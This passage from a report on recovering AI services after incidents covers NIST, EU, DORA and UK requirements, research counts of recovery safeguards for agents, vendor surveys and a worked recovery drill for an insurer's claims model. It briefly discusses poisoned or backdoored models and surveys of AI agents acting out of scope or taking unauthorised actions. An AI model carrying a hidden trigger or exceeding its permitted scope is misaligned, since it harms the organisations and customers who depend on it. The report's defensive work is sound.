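| Corrections and repeat failures in the following weeks | Whether the recovery lasted |

For the insurer that took until 20:00, a useful record might state that the first intrusion in the network logs was at 10:00 on Monday, that staff restored the copy from 02:00 that day, and that its hash matched one stored with another company. It would also state that staff replaced every access key, that the model passed all 3,000 test claims, and that 80 hours of work were lost. It should include the fact that nobody searched for hidden triggers. A customer could then see that the evidence for a clean copy is mainly the logs, and ask how the insurer knows that the intruder didn't arrive before Monday.

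## What rules require and how often recovery is tested

An insurer can disclose its restoration times and test results only if it has measured them. Standards and laws increasingly require organisations to prepare for recovery, but most do not specify how to test it or what result is good enough.

### NIST's recovery goals

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide from 2024, sets the most detailed goals. Under the framework, organisations should create, protect, maintain and test backups of their data. After an incident, they should check the integrity of a backup before restoring from it, then check the integrity of whatever they restored and confirm "normal operating status". Finally, they should declare the end of recovery "based on criteria" and complete the documentation.

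The framework doesn't supply criteria for declaring recovery. One hospital could declare it when its server replies to a request, while another might wait until its triage model has passed 3,000 test cases. The framework also leaves open whether "integrity" means more than matching hashes.

The draft AI profile by Megas and colleagues adds advice on AI to each goal, with separate advice for organisations securing their AI systems and for those using AI to defend their networks.

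| Goal in the framework | Added for securing AI systems | Added for AI used in cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the recovery plan | Recovery may involve extra work, such as retraining | Evaluate whether the defences are reliable again; retrain or return to a safer checkpoint if necessary |
| Check backups before use | The model's data may have caused the incident and may need changing | Test copies of models and datasets for poisoning or drift |
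| Check restored assets and confirm normal operation | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" | Look for remaining poison, and confirm accuracy and the false alarm rate |
| Declare the end of recovery | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" | Keep model logs and records of origin, and report how the defences performed |

The most important checks for a restored model therefore appear only in the advice on cyber defence. A hospital following the draft literally would check a restored triage model as it would any other software, but would check a restored network-monitoring model for poisoning. A poisoned triage model could do at least as much harm, so the difference is hard to justify.

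NIST may change this. The slides for its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) put the meaning of "standard cybersecurity practices apply" up for discussion in April 2026. They also state that AI systems will need controls largely similar to those for any other software. That is true of passwords and backups, but much less so of checking what a restored model will do.

NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026, but in November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the preliminary draft of December 2025 as the latest and gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also lists an update of SP 800-61, its general incident response guidelines, as future work.

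Under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, US federal agencies have a firmer duty to test their contingency plans, review the results and correct any problems. Each agency chooses how often to test and what kind of test to run.

### European and UK rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which providers can achieve in part through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers also need measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. Article 9 requires them to test a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could meet all these requirements by testing only a healthy system, because neither article mentions removing a model and restoring it.

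Under the July 2026 postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Financial firms in the EU have had stricter duties since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems in those tests. When a firm restores a backup on its own systems, it must use machines separated from the source machines and check that the data are intact. It also needs a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function.

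DORA covers computer systems in general, so it applies to a bank's credit model even though it has no requirements specific to models. A bank could pass its yearly test if it restored the model within its time limit and reconciled every customer record, even if the restored copy was poisoned.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and operators "shall" create, test and maintain a recovery plan, and operators "should" ensure they can restore a known good state. An organisation can therefore follow the code without being able to restore that state. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

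| | Does it require a recovery test? | Who sees the result? | What counts as passing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and draft AI profile | It is voluntary; it asks for tested backups but sets no frequency | The organisation | The organisation's own criteria |
| EU AI Act | It requires tests before sale but doesn't mention restoration | The provider, authorities on request, and an outside assessor for some systems | Thresholds the provider chose in advance |
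| DORA | Yes, at least once a year | The firm's management, and supervisors on request | The firm's own limits on time and data loss, with data intact |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Yes, for organisations that adopt them, with no set frequency | The organisation | Not defined |

Only DORA sets how often recovery must be tested, and none of these rules specifies how a restored model must behave. Leaving that open may be reasonable, since a fraud detector and a surgical robot need different tests. But regulators could require each organisation to write down its pass conditions before a test and show them to someone outside the team. Otherwise, a team that misses its target can lower it afterwards.

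### Recovery in the research literature

Published research offers few tested recovery methods. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 papers, security advisories and incident reports on attacks against AI agents. It listed the 452 distinct safeguards that these sources described or tested and sorted them by purpose.

| Type of safeguard | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
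| Preventive | Keeps the attack out | 247 |
| Detective | Notices suspicious content or behaviour | 141 |
| Containment | Limits the damage | 48 |
| Corrective | Cleans memory, removes poisoned documents, rolls back software or replaces the agent | 14 |
| Recovery | Supports the response afterwards, for example by keeping logs, revoking access or warning others | 2 |

The count of two recovery measures is misleading by itself, because most of what this report calls recovery is in the corrective category. Together, the two categories contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5% of all safeguards. The split between categories is also uncertain, because the two people who independently coded the sources agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time when both had identified it. Reclassifying a few safeguards could easily double that count, but recovery would still be a small share of the total.

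The review also counted 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. In 382 of them (58%), the source offered no test of the safeguard against that attack. Of the 278 tested pairs, Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. These figures cover safeguards of every type, so they don't show how well the 16 corrective and recovery measures work.

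The selection of sources probably lowered the count. A source had to describe an attack, which excluded research on recovering from ordinary crashes. The search also stopped in July 2026, a month before Wu and colleagues published *Safe to Resume?*, their study of unsafe rollbacks.

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and recorded which stages of handling that information each work covers, including recovery. Retrieval appears in 269 works and rollback in 27 (6%). A work counted towards rollback if it offered any way of rolling back, even an untested one. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required.

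Eight of the sixteen steps in building the collection targeted neglected subjects such as rollback, deletion and permissions. These steps added 171 works, so the 6% is more likely to overstate the share of research on rollback than to understate it. That share rose from zero among works from 2023 to just under 10% among those from 2026. A second coder checked 236 works without seeing the first coder's labels, and the two coders' agreement on the stages was 0.82.

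The two counts measure different things and probably draw on some of the same papers, so they can't be added together. Both show that researchers have studied how agents are attacked, or how they remember, much more than how to restore them. The experiments on protected backups and memory repair described earlier are the kind of measurement that Ding and colleagues found missing.

### What users report

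A shortage of papers on recovery doesn't establish that recovery is rare, because a software company may restore agents every week without publishing anything about it. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) tests this possibility by looking for public reports of recovery in real use, covering 12 platforms for long-running agents, 26 coding tools and 12 research prototypes.

The objection is partly right. Of the 38 platforms and coding tools, 37 document a way to resume from a checkpoint and 34 a way to undo changes. For 36 of them, at least one user had reported relying on a recovery mechanism, but the reported results were poor.

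| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Run fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Logs that helped someone repair the run | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and isolation | 39 | 3 |
| All | 128 | 19 |

Of the other 109 runs, 54 recovered partially, 45 failed and 10 had unclear outcomes. In one report, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes as well. Logs worked comparatively well because they let a person work out what had happened and repair it.

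These figures aren't success rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub's issue pages, where people go when something breaks and have little reason to mention a checkpoint that worked. The total also includes at most one report for each mechanism in each system, so a tool with millions of users counts the same as an obscure one. AI agents did the initial coding, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label against the evidence.

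The research prototypes' developers made 56 promises about recovery and backed 12 of them with a formal definition or proof, but Hapuarachchi found no evidence from real use for any of them. Three prototypes had measured compensating actions, such as refunds. None of the 38 platforms and coding tools offered this for an agent's outside actions. Developers of these platforms and tools also rarely published measurements of how well their recovery features worked, so buyers have little evidence for comparing tools.

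### What surveys show, and who paid for them

Surveys reach companies that never post on GitHub, but vendors often pay for them. Keepit, which sells cloud backup, sponsored a survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers. According to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, while 32% said they tested those plans monthly. In *The illusion of control*, an article on Keepit's site, Larsen (2026) argues that recovery habits have barely changed while AI use has accelerated.

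The gap between 94% and 32% is less serious than it looks, because a company that tests every quarter falls outside the 32% but still tests four times as often as DORA requires. The survey also relies on respondents' own descriptions of their tests, and some might count a meeting to review the plan as a test.

Another widely reported figure is that only 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions. It appears in a press release carried by the news agency AAP. The training company Enterprise DNA also reports the figure and links the study to the Economist and to Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software. If Rubrik paid for the study, it had an interest in a low figure. Whether a rollback method is "robust" is also a matter of opinion, so the figure reflects organisations' confidence in their methods as well as whether they have tested them.

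Claims about how many companies have reversed an AI agent's actions need care, because two surveys by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) are easy to confuse. In the first, more than three-quarters of 336 IT professionals had needed to reverse decisions driven by AI, according to Enterprise DNA's *EMA* (2026). It is unclear whether another company paid for this survey. EMA compiled the second for Cequence Security, a security vendor, from the answers of 202 technology and security leaders. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 79% from that survey, but this is the share of organisations running generative AI and AI agents at the same time, not the share that had reversed an agent's actions.

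Even the first survey provides little evidence about recovery, because a manager can reverse an AI-driven decision, such as a loan rejection, without restoring or checking a system.

In the Cequence survey, about 32% of respondents said they could detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes using automated tools, while 55% said they needed hours and manual work. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 32% would be roughly 26% to 39%. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. Without these records, a team can't tell which checkpoint predates the problem, or be sure that it has stopped every affected agent.

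In a survey by the communications company Sinch, reported by CX Dive, three-quarters of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers said their organisations had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that dealt with customers. The share was 81% among organisations with mature rules for managing AI, which may have been better at spotting trouble or more willing to act on it. Sinch uses "rollback" to mean withdrawing the product, so the survey shows that companies can switch agents off but not whether they can restore them safely.

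### Official audits and exercises

Government auditors have no stake in selling backup software, and they can demand evidence instead of relying on a questionnaire. Their work so far covers either the recovery of ordinary computer systems or the risks of AI. In January 2025, the UK's National Audit Office reported that independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps in resilience, including in response planning. An AI service that runs on such systems inherits their weaknesses, but the audit didn't test whether anyone could restore a model.

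In December 2024, the US Government Accountability Office examined how federal agencies had assessed the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. None had properly measured how large the risks were, so none had fully matched its proposed safeguards to them. Without an estimate of the harm from losing an AI system, an agency has no sound basis for deciding how quickly to restore it.

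Financial supervisors have the most experience testing recovery. They run joint exercises in which banks respond to a simulated cyberattack or loss of infrastructure. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in a 2024 survey that 75% of responding UK financial firms used AI, and that outside companies supplied about a third of the applications. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the two regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

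The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 with AI companies and other government bodies. It used the lessons in a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. Both exercises were *tabletop exercises*, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. Participants can discover that two teams each expect the other to call the supplier, but an unreadable backup would go unnoticed because nobody tries to open it.

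### A recovery drill for an AI service

A recovery drill can find such a fault. Suppose an insurer runs its claims assistant on its own machines. The insurer accepts an outage of at most 6 hours and a loss of at most 12 hours of recent work, such as updates to the assistant's settings and case notes. It saves a protected backup every 8 hours, most recently at 22:00 and 06:00.

An organiser from outside the recovery team prepares the drill. In the scenario, an intruder altered the model at 04:00. The organiser gives the team realistic logs and practice backups, and the 06:00 copy contains a harmless planted change. The team has to work out when the intruder arrived. The pass conditions are fixed in writing beforehand.

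| Completed at | Step | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Stop the main model and revoke its access keys | The model decides no more claims, and clerks are handling urgent ones by 09:15 |
| 09:50 | Choose a backup | The team picks the 22:00 copy, can justify the choice from the logs, and matches its hash to a record stored elsewhere |
| 10:40 | Restore the copy on rebuilt machines with new keys | The restored files match their hashes, and every old key fails |
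| 12:10 | Run 3,000 fixed test claims | The model makes no improper payments, and at least 2,985 decisions match those of the original clean model |
| 12:30 | Start sending the model a fifth of new claims | For an hour, clerks check every decision and find no serious error or duplicate payment |
| 13:30 | Send the model all new claims and declare recovery | Every claim received since 09:00 is decided once or still in the queue, and both limits are met |

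The choice of backup is the hardest step. The 06:00 copy would lose only 3 hours of work but restore the intruder's change. The 22:00 copy would avoid that but lose 11 hours, just within the limit. If a drill used only clean backups, the team could do well by always choosing the newest.

The insurer also has to know that its tests can detect a bad model. The organiser can check this by running the tests on a copy altered to make improper payments on 0.2% of claims. With 3,000 test claims, the chance that this copy makes no improper payments is 0.998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. With 500 claims, it would be 37%, so the insurer would often approve the damaged copy. Even 3,000 claims can't rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the evidence that the backup predates the intrusion matters as much as the test results.

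In this example, the outage lasts 4.5 hours, including 1.5 hours of behaviour tests. If the insurer stopped the clock when the model first replied, at 10:40, it would record an outage of only 1 hour 40 minutes, before anyone had tested the model. The time limit should therefore cover everything up to the declaration of recovery. An observer should take the times from system logs where possible, because people under pressure remember them badly.

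The insurer should also record the backlog. At the daily rates in the earlier example of a three-day outage, and with an eight-hour day, a little over 200 claims will be waiting at 13:30, and clearing them will take about two more working days. The insurer has met its 6-hour limit, but some customers will wait much longer.

A live drill can delay urgent claims, so the insurer can rehearse first on a copy of the service. It can then remove the live model on a quiet day, keeping it ready to restore. It should also set a stopping rule, such as ending the drill if any urgent claim waits more than an hour. An insurer that rents its model can still restore its own instructions, documents and settings from a backup, switch to its second provider, and run the same test claims there.

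Even if the insurer passed 12 monthly drills in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 22%. After ten passes in yearly drills, the bound would be 26%, and by then the staff and the model would probably have changed. The calculation assumes that real incidents resemble the drills, so the organiser should vary the time of the intrusion, the part that fails and the people on duty. A failed drill may be more useful than another pass, because the insurer learns what to fix while the original model is still available.
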